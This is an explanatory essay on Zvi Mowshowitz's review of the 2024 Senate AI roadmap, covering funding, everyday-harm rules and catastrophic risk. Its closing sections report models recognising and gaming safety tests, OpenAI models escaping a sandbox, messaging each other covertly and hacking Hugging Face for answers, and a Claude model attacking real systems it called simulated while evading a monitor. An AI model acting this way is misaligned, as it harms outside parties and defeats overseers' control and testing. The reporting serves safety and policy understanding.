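# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the 2024 Senate AI roadmap

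## What was the Senate roadmap, and why did Mowshowitz review it line by line?

On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap listing things that Senate committees might do about AI. The group's four members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Later that month the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, went through the roadmap in order, from research funding to space debris, and gave an opinion on almost every item.

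### Where the roadmap came from

The group formed early in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). The four senators said they started outside the committees because Senate committees divide their work by subject, such as commerce or the armed forces, and AI falls partly under nearly all of them. They held three briefings for their colleagues in the summer of 2023. The last was a classified session for all senators, the first such session to deal only with AI.

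Nine meetings, called the AI Insight Forums, followed between 13 September and 6 December 2023. More than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups took part, and senators moderated. The first forum was general and drew the famous names, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Each of the others covered a single subject, and the eighth forum was on long-term risk. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer told the Senate that more than 70 senators had come to at least one forum, and that industry leaders had sat beside people from civil rights groups, labour and the creative trades.

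*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) noted that some senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned whether the forums were open and inclusive enough. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the forums a "dream scenario for the tech industry" in FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*. The attendance lists support her description of the first forum, where about half of the 31 guests came from technology companies and three led trade unions. They support it less well for some later forums, such as the one on the workforce, where five of the 15 guests were union officials.

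The subjects of the last eight forums became the roadmap's eight chapters:

- **Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI:** money for research, chips, government computing and defence, and help for small businesses.
- **AI and the Workforce:** retraining, consultation with workers, immigration of skilled engineers and scientists.
- **High Impact Uses of AI:** how existing law applies to AI in areas such as lending, housing and health care, and the protection of children.
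- **Elections and Democracy:** ways to mark AI-generated election material.
- **Privacy and Liability:** a federal privacy law, and who should answer for harm.
- **Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright:** disclosure, training data, copies of people's voices and faces.
- **Safeguarding Against AI Risks:** testing of AI models, and when the law should require it.
- **National Security:** military recruitment, export controls, secrets, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

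The chapters vary widely in length. Innovation fills more than four pages, while elections and privacy share a single page. Most of the last ten pages are an appendix with the attendance lists and a paragraph or so on what people said at each forum.

### What kind of document it is

The roadmap is not a bill and has no legal force. The senators ask for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI but attach no budget to the request. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted over 80 recommendations. In most of them, the working group "encourages" a committee to consider, explore, review or develop something.

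*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024), published the day the roadmap was released, sorts the roadmap's items into spending, new legislation and further study. These categories are helpful, but the difference between the last two is small. For example, the new legislation category includes an item on the unauthorized use of a person's name, face or voice, in which the senators ask committees to "consider whether there is a need for legislation".

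One of the shortest recommendations shows how far the roadmap's proposals are from becoming law. In the chapter on AI risks, the senators encourage the relevant committees to "explore whether there is a need" for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would link AI companies with the federal government so that officials could monitor risks. The senators don't name the committees, so one would first have to decide that the recommendation applied to it, study the question through hearings or staff work, and conclude that the center was needed. Then a senator would have to introduce a bill, the committee would have to approve it, and the full Senate would have to pass it, which for most bills means finding 60 votes to end debate. The House would have to pass the same text and the president would have to sign it. A bill that isn't enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapses,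 and in May 2024 the 118th Congress had less than eight months left. Zvi described the senators as "encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something", and added that the same was true of the entire document.

Congress first passes an authorization, a law that creates a programme, defines what it may do and often names a sum that may be spent on it. To provide the money, Congress must pass a separate law called an appropriation, normally afresh each year, and it can appropriate less than the authorized sum or nothing at all. The senators treat these steps separately for the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers access to computing power, data and AI models, which was then running as a pilot. They ask the Senate to authorize it by passing the CREATE AI Act and, as a further step, to fund it.

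Zvi missed the distinction at one point. The senators also want money for "outstanding" accounts under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Zvi took this to mean distributing funds that the act had already provided. A reader commented that the act had mostly funded the chips half directly but had only authorized the science half, and that Congress had never appropriated the full amounts. The roadmap's wording fits the reader's account, since the senators describe the accounts as "not yet fully funded" and most of the accounts listed belong to science agencies and national laboratories.

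### Schumer's defence

Critics immediately objected that the roadmap lacked specific calls to action and legislative proposals, according to Frazier. Schumer answered that its purpose was to inform the committees and strengthen their position, not to produce legislation itself. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said on the Senate floor that week. At a press conference the same week, FedScoop reported, he denied that the group had ever meant to supplant the committees. In the roadmap, the senators write that they set out to "complement" them. Schumer also told NPR (2024) that the Senate would not pursue one large package, and that each committee would take forward the parts in its own field.

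This accurately describes how the Senate works. It also had the advantage of letting easy items move without waiting for hard ones. On the day Schumer spoke, for example, the Rules Committee was working through three bills on AI and elections. He hoped for some legislation by the end of the year. But when his colleague Young was asked a week earlier whether Congress would pass a major bill to regulate AI, he replied "Not in the really near term", according to The Washington Times (2024).

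But this defence only partly answers the complaint, because the four senators could leave legislating to the committees and still recommend what to legislate, as they did in places. They cite six pending Senate bills by number: four in the chapter on innovation, one in the chapter on the workforce, and one, on finance, in the chapter on high-impact uses. The chapters on AI risks and national security cite none. Respect for the committees therefore does not fully explain the vagueness. It was greatest on some of the questions where experts disagreed most, and the senators, who came from both parties and wanted a joint text, may have been able to agree on little else.

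### The reviewer and the rule

Mowshowitz publishes as Zvi on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In 2024 Zvi wrote a very long post on AI every week, with separate posts for subjects that needed more room. Zvi considers existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future, the "highest stakes question" in the roadmap, but does not favor regulation in general. Zvi is positive about most present-day uses of AI, wants far more skilled immigration, and distrusts subsidies and paperwork. In the same month, Colorado passed a law against algorithmic bias, which Zvi judged in *AI #65* to be worse than a California bill about catastrophic risk and much harder to comply with.

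Mowshowitz compares the roadmap with that California bill, SB 1047, throughout the review. The bill, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of AI models more capable than any yet released to test them for safety and take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, on the scale of mass deaths. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

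RTFB stands for "read the bill", with an expletive before the last word. Because the roadmap is a report, the review opens by changing the B to an R. The rule came from a frustration Zvi had described a few days earlier. People kept making exaggerated or plainly false statements about AI bills, and often the same people had correctly identified another bill as terrible. Readers who trusted them on the bad bills had to read the text to tell when they were wrong about a reasonable one. When Zvi read the bills, they nearly always turned out to be bad, but not as bad as their critics had claimed.

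Press coverage gives a small example of why this matters. On the day of release, Jalonick (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the roadmap proposed spending at least $32 billion over the next three years, but the senators had written "per year".

Zvi mostly kept to the rule. In the week of the release, he said in *AI #64* only that the roadmap required close attention, and he put off the analysis. His next weekly post listed it again among the topics still to come, saying "This is definitely RTFB. Don't assume anything until then." The economist Tyler Cowen had meanwhile declared that the AI safety movement died that May, and Zvi put off replying to that too because he wanted to deal with the roadmap first. He made one exception in that second post, where he passed on, with approval, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's praise for the roadmap's call for more high-skilled immigration.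 Zvi already wanted that policy, so the exact wording mattered little.

*The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* (2024) appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, on 25 May, ten days after the roadmap. The copy on Zvi's own blog may be a day older. Zvi goes through the roadmap in order, restating each item in plain and often mocking words and then saying whether it seems good, useless or alarming. He quotes most of the recommendations in the chapter on AI risks in full because "one must parse carefully".

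A line-by-line review suits the roadmap better than a summary would. Each of its 80 recommendations carries so little force that a reader's impression of the document depends heavily on which ones they notice, and the chapter titles don't reliably show where to find a topic. For instance, the passages on AGI and on controls built into AI chips are in the chapter on national security, not the one on AI risks.

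A close reading of a text like this cannot show which items are there because a senator intends to act on them and which are there because leaving them out would have offended somebody. Zvi admitted to having no experience with similar documents or with reading between their lines, and repeated near the end that interpreting them was "not my area of expertise". That warning is worth taking seriously, since the slip over the CHIPS and Science Act came from not knowing a convention of congressional budgeting. Zvi also first read a sentence about the Food and Drug Administration as bad news for AI medical products, then passed on a correction from someone who thought the sentence was probably coded support for letting companies certify their own software updates.

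With that caveat, Zvi thought the roadmap was far from the report a person with these worries would have wanted, but closer to it than he had expected before looking at the details. He found it hard not to consider the roadmap a win, and wrote that "at bare minimum, it is not a loss."

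## What did the review say about the money and the rules on everyday harms?

The senators took their figure of $32 billion a year from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent federal body that advised Congress from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led it. The commission estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020. According to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024), it wanted Congress to keep doubling that sum, to $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after.

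According to the roadmap's appendix, everyone at the forum on innovation agreed that the government should spend at least this much. The 21 guests included the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, and several professors at universities that receive federal research grants, so their agreement is weak evidence that the sum was right.

Actual spending was nowhere near the schedule. The spending column below adds up agency totals from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), excluding the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA.

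| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Non-defence AI research | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | $4.9 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) | $12.7 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (White House request) | $29.8 billion |

Congress would have had to add $29 billion a year to the 2024 level to reach $32 billion. The comparison is rough because the senators' list also includes non-research items, such as election-security grants and building repairs.

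Congress had capped ordinary spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the senators wanted emergency appropriations, which don't count against such caps. Zvi thought they had turned the commission's three-year increase into a demand for $32 billion at once. The roadmap's wording is a little softer, since the senators want to reach the target "as soon as possible" and use emergency money to fill the gap. But Zvi's reading was fair, because Schumer told the Senate on the day of release that the group recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", according to the Congressional Record (2024).

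### What Zvi would have paid for

The senators list twelve priorities for the non-defence money but don't give a cost for any of them. Zvi objected that anyone asking for a long list of things totalling $32 billion should say what each one costs. He suspected the senators had taken the commission's total and then written down everything they wanted.

Mowshowitz didn't mind that the roadmap had no plan to pay for its proposed spending. He expected any reasonable version of the programme to repay its cost through economic growth, and noted that official budget projections included almost no growth from AI. But he gave no estimate of the return, and he expected a good part of the money to achieve little.

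Zvi most liked the items that would make the government itself more competent. He wanted agencies to modernize their computers, use AI to deliver services, and search federal rules for inefficiencies, and he thought even badly run versions of this would be worth the money. He also welcomed funding for two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did much of the government's work on AI safety, and he considered it severely underfunded. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, including those on advanced chips, and the senators wanted to give it more staff and better software.

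Zvi expected waste where he thought companies already had better incentives than the government, as in research on manufacturing techniques, and where the senators wanted to spread money around the country. He read their wish for "all 50 states" to take part in AI research as pork, meaning money that legislators steer towards their own voters. He was just as doubtful about help for small businesses, though most of that falls outside the $32 billion, in a later list of requests such as outreach by the Small Business Administration. From that list he singled out a proposed report by the head of Congress's audit office on federal laws that affect innovation and competition in AI. He would much rather have removed barriers than handed out money.

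Mowshowitz was torn about funding chips. Better hardware speeds up the AI progress that worries him, but the United States depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, and he valued the US lead over China. He thought chips could plausibly absorb most of the $32 billion.

The roadmap gives less support for this than Zvi supposed. One item calls for research on high-end AI chips, "as needed". But he mistook a second item for chip money too, because he misread the CHIPS and Science Act accounts, an error that a reader corrected. Of the five accounts that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group names there, only the Energy Department's microelectronics programmes are mainly about chips. The reader's point about missing money also held up, since SCSP (2024), a non-profit that Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, still described the act as underfunded that September.

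### The pork-barrel charge

The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, in *The AI Pork Barrel Arrives* (2024), accused Schumer of finding "a new excuse to spend $32 billion a year". The board asked why Washington needed to subsidize AI if, as Schumer had said, it changes too quickly to regulate. It cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that private U.S. investment in AI would reach $82 billion the next year, more than twice China's. It accepted that government should pay for pure research that companies won't do, but thought that government allocates capital poorly beyond that. The board would rather have spent the money on Navy ships.

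Zvi mostly agreed. He mocked Schumer's warning that China would get ahead if it invested $50 billion and "we" invested nothing, since American companies were already investing far more. He made exceptions for safety research, which companies tend to underfund because everyone shares the benefit, and for the government's own use of AI, including in defence. He disagreed about the ships, which he expected AI to make obsolete. He also complained that the board had overlooked how much of the $32 billion was for defence or government services.

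The part about government services is correct, but the part about defence is wrong. The senators describe the $32 billion as "non-defense" and list twelve defence priorities separately, without a dollar figure. The non-defence list mentions the Defense Department only once, as one of four agencies that would support chip research. At the press conference on the roadmap, Schumer said he expected the defence money to be "probably about as large as the non-defense", Ambrose reported. That would have brought the total to around $64 billion a year, twice the figure Zvi and the Journal were arguing about. The defence money would also have far exceeded the $8 billion a year that the commission had requested for defence AI research by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

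The Journal's exception for pure research covers more of the list than its headline suggests, because much of the money would have gone to science agencies and national laboratories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in its *Innovation Lightbulb* that private research builds on knowledge from public research, and that companies underinvest in subjects such as security, privacy and understanding how AI models work. This is a good argument for some public money, but it doesn't show that $32 billion is the right amount.

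### Two tax changes instead

Zvi thought tax changes would help small companies more than loans and grants would. His first idea was to tax small businesses at lower rates than big ones, with further breaks for young companies' investors and employees so that help would arrive before a company made a profit. He did not discuss the drawback that lower rates would also reward companies for staying small.

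His second idea was to repair Section 174 of the tax code. Companies could once deduct the whole cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. A change in the 2017 tax law, effective in 2022, made them spread the cost of domestic research over five years and deduct only a tenth of it in the first. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on programmers broke even, but it had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate.

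The House had passed a fix in January 2024 by 357 votes to 70. Zvi ranked it far above "all these dinky little subsidies", but he had heard that Senate Republicans were holding it up over other parts of the package and that Schumer wouldn't reopen the deal. The bill failed in the Senate that August. Congress made the fix in the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025, which lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and lets smaller ones apply the rule back to 2022.

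### What became of the money

The $32 billion never came. After Republicans won back the Senate in November 2024, Andrew Lokay of the research firm Beacon Policy Advisors predicted in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* that the spending would be "a tough sell", and that AI money for defence stood a better chance. The next year's budget bill fits his prediction. The Intercept (2025) reported that the House version included $450 million for AI and autonomous systems in naval shipbuilding and $250 million for AI at Cyber Command.

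The White House asked for a third less for civilian research in fiscal 2026 than agencies had received the year before. NIST, one of the agencies Zvi most wanted Congress to fund, avoided the deepest proposed cuts, but its AI research budget would barely grow, from about $52 million in fiscal 2024 to $54 million in the 2026 request.

The roadmap called for the CREATE AI Act, one of its least controversial items, which would make the pilot National AI Research Resource permanent. Zvi admitted he had only skimmed the bill, and dismissed it as light on details and probably "more pork". The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. House members reintroduced it in March 2025. Three of the roadmap's four senators, all except Schumer, reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young,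 Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). The House committee approved it again on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

### The rules Zvi told companies to fear

Zvi thought the proposals on everyday harms threatened AI companies far more than any bill on catastrophic risk did. In his view, a small company that feared California's SB 1047 but not a duty to protect children was worried about the wrong thing. SB 1047 covered only developers of the most powerful models, while a rule about children would apply to the small company's own product. He made the same argument about bias, copyright and explainability (a company's ability to show how its system reaches a decision). If he were lobbying for technology companies, especially small ones, he would have put much more effort into preventing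 these rules.

Some of the proposals are milder than Zvi made them sound. He described a requirement to take reasonable steps to protect children, but the senators suggest only that companies "take reasonable steps to consider such risks" when they design and run a product. A company might satisfy that with a documented review. He summed up their message to companies with opaque systems as "Tough", but they write that opacity "may be unacceptable" only where existing law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. On copyright, they ask whether developers should have to be open about their training data but don't say whether training on protected work should be legal.

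Mowshowitz had better reason to be alarmed by another item, in which the senators ask committees to review whether further uses of AI should be "extremely limited or banned". They don't say which uses they mean or how a committee should choose them.

Campaigners for strict rules found little to like in the roadmap. In Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights complained that the senators had focused almost entirely on investment that would strengthen Big Tech.

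Zvi also worried about two proposals on consultation. The senators want developers and users of AI to consult workers, unions and other groups, and they want federal agencies to consider the views of employees and the public when they buy or use AI. Zvi expected such duties to be useless but mostly harmless, though he feared they might grow as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) had. Since 1970, that law has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Zvi said its drafters gave little thought to the procedure, which grew until it was strangling the economy. If a similar duty covered only federal agencies, it could stop the government from using AI well while doing nothing to restrain the companies building frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

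The comparison identifies a real danger but leaves out the importance of lawsuits. NEPA became so powerful largely because a project's opponents could argue in court that an agency's study was inadequate. The senators propose no such right, and a duty to consult would be much easier to ignore without one. Whether Zvi's fear came true would depend on the wording of a later bill, and he conceded that the proposals might come to nothing.

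Laws passed since 2024 mostly support his claim about which rules would reach ordinary companies. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law burdens these platforms more than developers of AI models, but it applies to small platforms as well as large ones.

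New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, injured users can sue. Neither law exempts small companies, whereas California's 2025 law on frontier models imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Zvi was therefore right about which kind of law a start-up with a chatbot should watch.

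These laws give less support to his warning that everyday-harm rules could "bury your company". Telling users that they are talking to a machine costs a company little, and Zvi himself proposed in the review that companies label any message that a reasonable person might think came from a human, which is close to the test California adopted.

Congress has been slower than Zvi feared. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Roll Call after the 2024 elections that lawmakers had little interest in rules on bias. Zvi had expected the senators to be serious about AI-made child sexual abuse material, but a House bill against it had not advanced beyond introduction by May 2026, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills. The House's version of the 2025 budget bill would even have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, with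 few exceptions, as the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned at the time. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

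## What did the review find on catastrophic risk, and does the text bear it out?

The senators rarely mention the largest risks. Zvi reported that the words "existential" and "catastrophic" appear once each in the roadmap, both in the appendix, and that "extinction" doesn't appear at all. He found no mention of people losing control of AI, and he found AGI mentioned only in the last chapter, on national security.

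All of this is correct. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group mentions "catastrophic and existential risks" in a single phrase in its summary of the eighth forum, where guests "varied substantially in their level of concern". The senators come closest to discussing loss of control in a remark that some tasks may need "a human in the loop" and in a paragraph on autonomous weapons.

But the senators also use the blunter phrase "doomsday scenarios", both in the same forum summary and in the introduction, where they list the threat of such scenarios among the risks that led them to form the group. Zvi quoted both passages, but he didn't take the phrase into account when he complained that the senators had treated the subject as unmentionable. However, none of their recommendations mentions doomsday.

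Zvi's explanation was that the group disagreed. At least one person involved had cared about existential risk and "got a bunch of good stuff through", while others were sceptical enough to keep the words out. He also suspected that the drafters wanted to avoid being accused of writing about science fiction.

The guests at the eighth forum disagreed about catastrophic risk. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had warned of human extinction, and Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who thought such fears were overblown. The roadmap contains no direct evidence of the senators' own views, and its proposals are inconclusive because a senator who worried only about China would also have wanted several of them.

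Zvi thought the ordinary language did little damage, since the proposals make sense without any talk of extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to want tests for a model that might help build a biological weapon. This argument holds for weapons and for theft by a rival country, but it is weaker for a model that causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it, a danger the senators never raise.

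### Eight proposals and their wording

In his conclusions, Zvi listed eight proposals as among the most important on existential risk. In one, the senators wondered whether very powerful AI systems should be treated similarly to information about nuclear weapons, which US law classifies as Restricted Data from the moment it exists. Another concerns on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into an AI chip that let someone check or limit where and how it runs.

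| In the review's conclusions | In the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Requiring safety tests of frontier models before release | A framework for "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation" |
| Using computation or other proxies if tests are unreliable | "Explore proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" |
| Export controls on AI systems | A framework for deciding "when, or if" to impose them |
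| Treating very capable systems as Restricted Data | A framework for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it |
| Addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Money to assess and reduce them, and a look at two commissions' advice on bioweapons |
| On-chip governance | Investigate "the feasibility of options" for on-chip security |
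| International cooperation | Authority for agencies to make agreements with allies, and legislation on joint research institutes |
| Defining AGI and studying its risks | The same, plus "an appropriate policy framework" based on the results |

All eight items on the list are in the text, but several are weaker than the list suggests. The largest gap is in the first row. The senators want a committee to work out when requiring tests would be justified, rather than proposing a requirement themselves, and the committee could decide that it never is. They also encourage companies to test their systems and hold back any that "cannot meet industry standards", which leaves both the standards and the decision to industry.

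Zvi recognized this in the body of the review, where he called one of the testing proposals "a very light statement" and asked whether companies would comply and whether industry's standards would be good enough to keep people alive. He wrote that the senators "punt" on the answers. But his conclusions omit these qualifications, so a reader who skipped to the end would think the senators had gone further than they did.

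Zvi disagreed with the roadmap's wording on export controls. He thought national security would require controls on AI models once they became capable enough, so the only question was when. He also saw, though the senators don't mention it in that passage, that these controls can't work on a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone anywhere can download them.

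The Restricted Data proposal surprised Zvi most, and he couldn't remember considering it before. If the government classified a model as soon as it was trained, the developer couldn't publish it, and staff might need security clearances to work on it. He wondered whether that could happen at OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 2027. One weakness in the comparison with nuclear secrets is that an official can usually tell from its subject that a document is about bomb design, whereas nobody can tell what a new model can do without testing it.

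Two rows contain firmer requests than the others. The senators support funding for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and they ask committees to develop legislation on international research institutes. They limit that cooperation to allies and "like-minded" partners, an emphasis that worried Zvi. Zvi's list understates the text on AGI, since the senators want policy to follow from the study.

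Zvi also passed over two relevant items. He said he would copy out all the suggestions in the chapter on AI risks, but he left out the last one, that committees develop legislation supporting research on how to identify, assess and manage the risks of AI systems. It is the only explicit request for legislation in that chapter's list.

The review also omits the roadmap's paragraph on autonomous weapons. The senators ask committees to assess whether parts of the Defense Department's policy on "fully autonomous lethal weapon systems" should become law, or whether Congress needs notice when the military develops or deploys such weapons. If parts of the policy became law, the department could no longer change them on its own. For a reader worried about human control of AI, this is one of the more concrete ideas in the roadmap.

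### Why Zvi liked rules based on capabilities

Some guests at the forums wanted to use technical measures, such as the amount of training computation, to decide which AI systems need special rules. Others wanted to go by how a system is used, with stricter rules for a model that screens job applicants than for one that recommends films. The senators preferred to focus on a system's capabilities.

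Zvi called this "very good news". He thought that classifying models by what people say they plan to do with them was a "doomed approach", although many companies lobbied for it. Suppose a company sells a model as a chemistry tutor. A rule based on stated use would treat it as an educational product even if it could help a customer make a chemical weapon, while a rule based on capabilities would cover it whatever the company called it.

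Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point to Frazier. She welcomed rules aimed at specific biological capabilities rather than proxies such as computing power, and expected them not to affect most AI and biotechnology research. Zvi was less willing to give up the proxies. Computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a developer knows the amount used before anyone tests the model.

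A rule based on capabilities works only if somebody can measure them. Zvi thought the most obvious way for the senators' approach to go "horribly wrong" was overconfidence in those measurements.

### How a test can miss a danger

An evaluation can make a model look more capable than it is, for example because the developer trained it on the test questions. Zvi thought testers could mostly prevent this by keeping their questions private or changing them often. False negatives, in which a test fails to reveal a dangerous ability, worried him far more. He spent about ten minutes listing ways they could happen and came up with 15, which fall into roughly four kinds:

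- **Weak elicitation:** the testers don't get the model's best work out of it, because they lack the right prompts, tools, extra training or expert knowledge.
- **Wrong questions:** the danger lies in something nobody thought to test, or the model's answer is too advanced for the testers to understand.
- **Concealment:** the model recognizes the test and hides what it can do, or its developer has trained it to do so.
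- **Harm during the test:** the model escapes or attacks the testers' systems, or has already done something dangerous in training.

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary kind. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into more than 20 of 100 practice computer systems. Testers give a new model one attempt at each, with no special tools, and it gets into five. The company releases it without the safeguards. A month later, a customer gives the same model better tools and ten attempts at each system, and it gets into 40. The testers had used a poor set-up and mistaken the result for the limit of the model's ability.

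The senators' plan for proxies might not help here. They want committees to explore other measures where tests are "insufficient to directly measure capabilities", but the testers in this example don't know their tests are insufficient, because a false negative looks the same as a true one. To guard against this, the proxy would have to apply regardless of the test results, so that a model trained with far more computation than any before it would get the safeguards even if it scored five.

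This is close to what Zvi wanted. He would use evaluations, and he expected them to improve if many different people ran many different tests. He thought comparing a model with a similar one was much easier than discovering the limits of something new. For a model large enough to break new ground, he wouldn't trust a reassuring result, and he called for a mix of methods and "an extreme degree of caution". His only suggestion for how a committee might turn that into a rule was that any trigger for developers' own tests should be no higher than the threshold in California's SB 1047.

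### Do models behave differently under test?

Research since 2025 gives Zvi's worry about overconfidence a good deal of support. He had named METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of outside body that might do the testing. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on one of its models and thought some of the conclusions might be overconfident, including those on how reliably Anthropic could monitor the model. In a March 2026 review of a similar report, METR (2026) saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

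Even evaluators with unusually good access can't always tell what a model can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR saw a large amount of unpublished data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

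Models have also become better at recognizing tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to nearly matching American models within a few months. Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Discussing these figures, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had said little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

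Studies that try to measure the effect have had conflicting results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test, done in a couple of days, that added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share barely changed.

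In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

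So tests can make a model look less safe than it is, a possibility Zvi didn't discuss. These two studies are also about behaviour, while Zvi's list is about abilities. A model that behaves better when it notices a test hasn't necessarily hidden what it can do. The research supports his general distrust of test results more strongly than his specific fear that a model would pretend to be weak.

### Danger before release

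Zvi's second objection was that the senators assume a model is dangerous only once its developer releases it. He accepted that this was true in May 2024 but warned against building it into policy. He asked whether problems might arise before release, and said he doubted the senators were ready for the question.

The text mostly supports Mowshowitz. The senators want companies not to *release* systems that fail industry standards, and they want a framework for tests before *deployment*. Their proposal on classified systems does cover one earlier danger, since it applies to a model that an adversary acquires, and a spy could steal an unreleased model. They also want physical and cyber security standards. But they don't consider in any of these passages that an unreleased model might cause harm through its own actions.

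In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, several OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) described one of them as a research prototype "never intended for public release". A law that required evaluation before deployment would not have covered that prototype, because OpenAI had no plan to deploy it.

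According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began before the test, in training runs in May, when copies of a model found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, though the company had allowed neither. An internal team noticed some of this that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how serious it was. Zvi had put harm during a test and harm during training at the end of his list, which ran roughly from harmless to alarming.

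The news led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a configuration error. Anthropic attributed this mainly to an operational failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

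Anthropic revised its view within six weeks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and concluded that the models had also behaved badly. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

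Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. In Zvi's terms, the testers had asked the wrong questions, although they missed a tendency rather than an ability. When they built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third.

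One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the incident too. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

One of Zvi's fears was that a model might recognize a test and hide what it can do. In these cases, Mythos 5 instead treated the real world as a test and used its abilities against real systems.

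Other developers and testers had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

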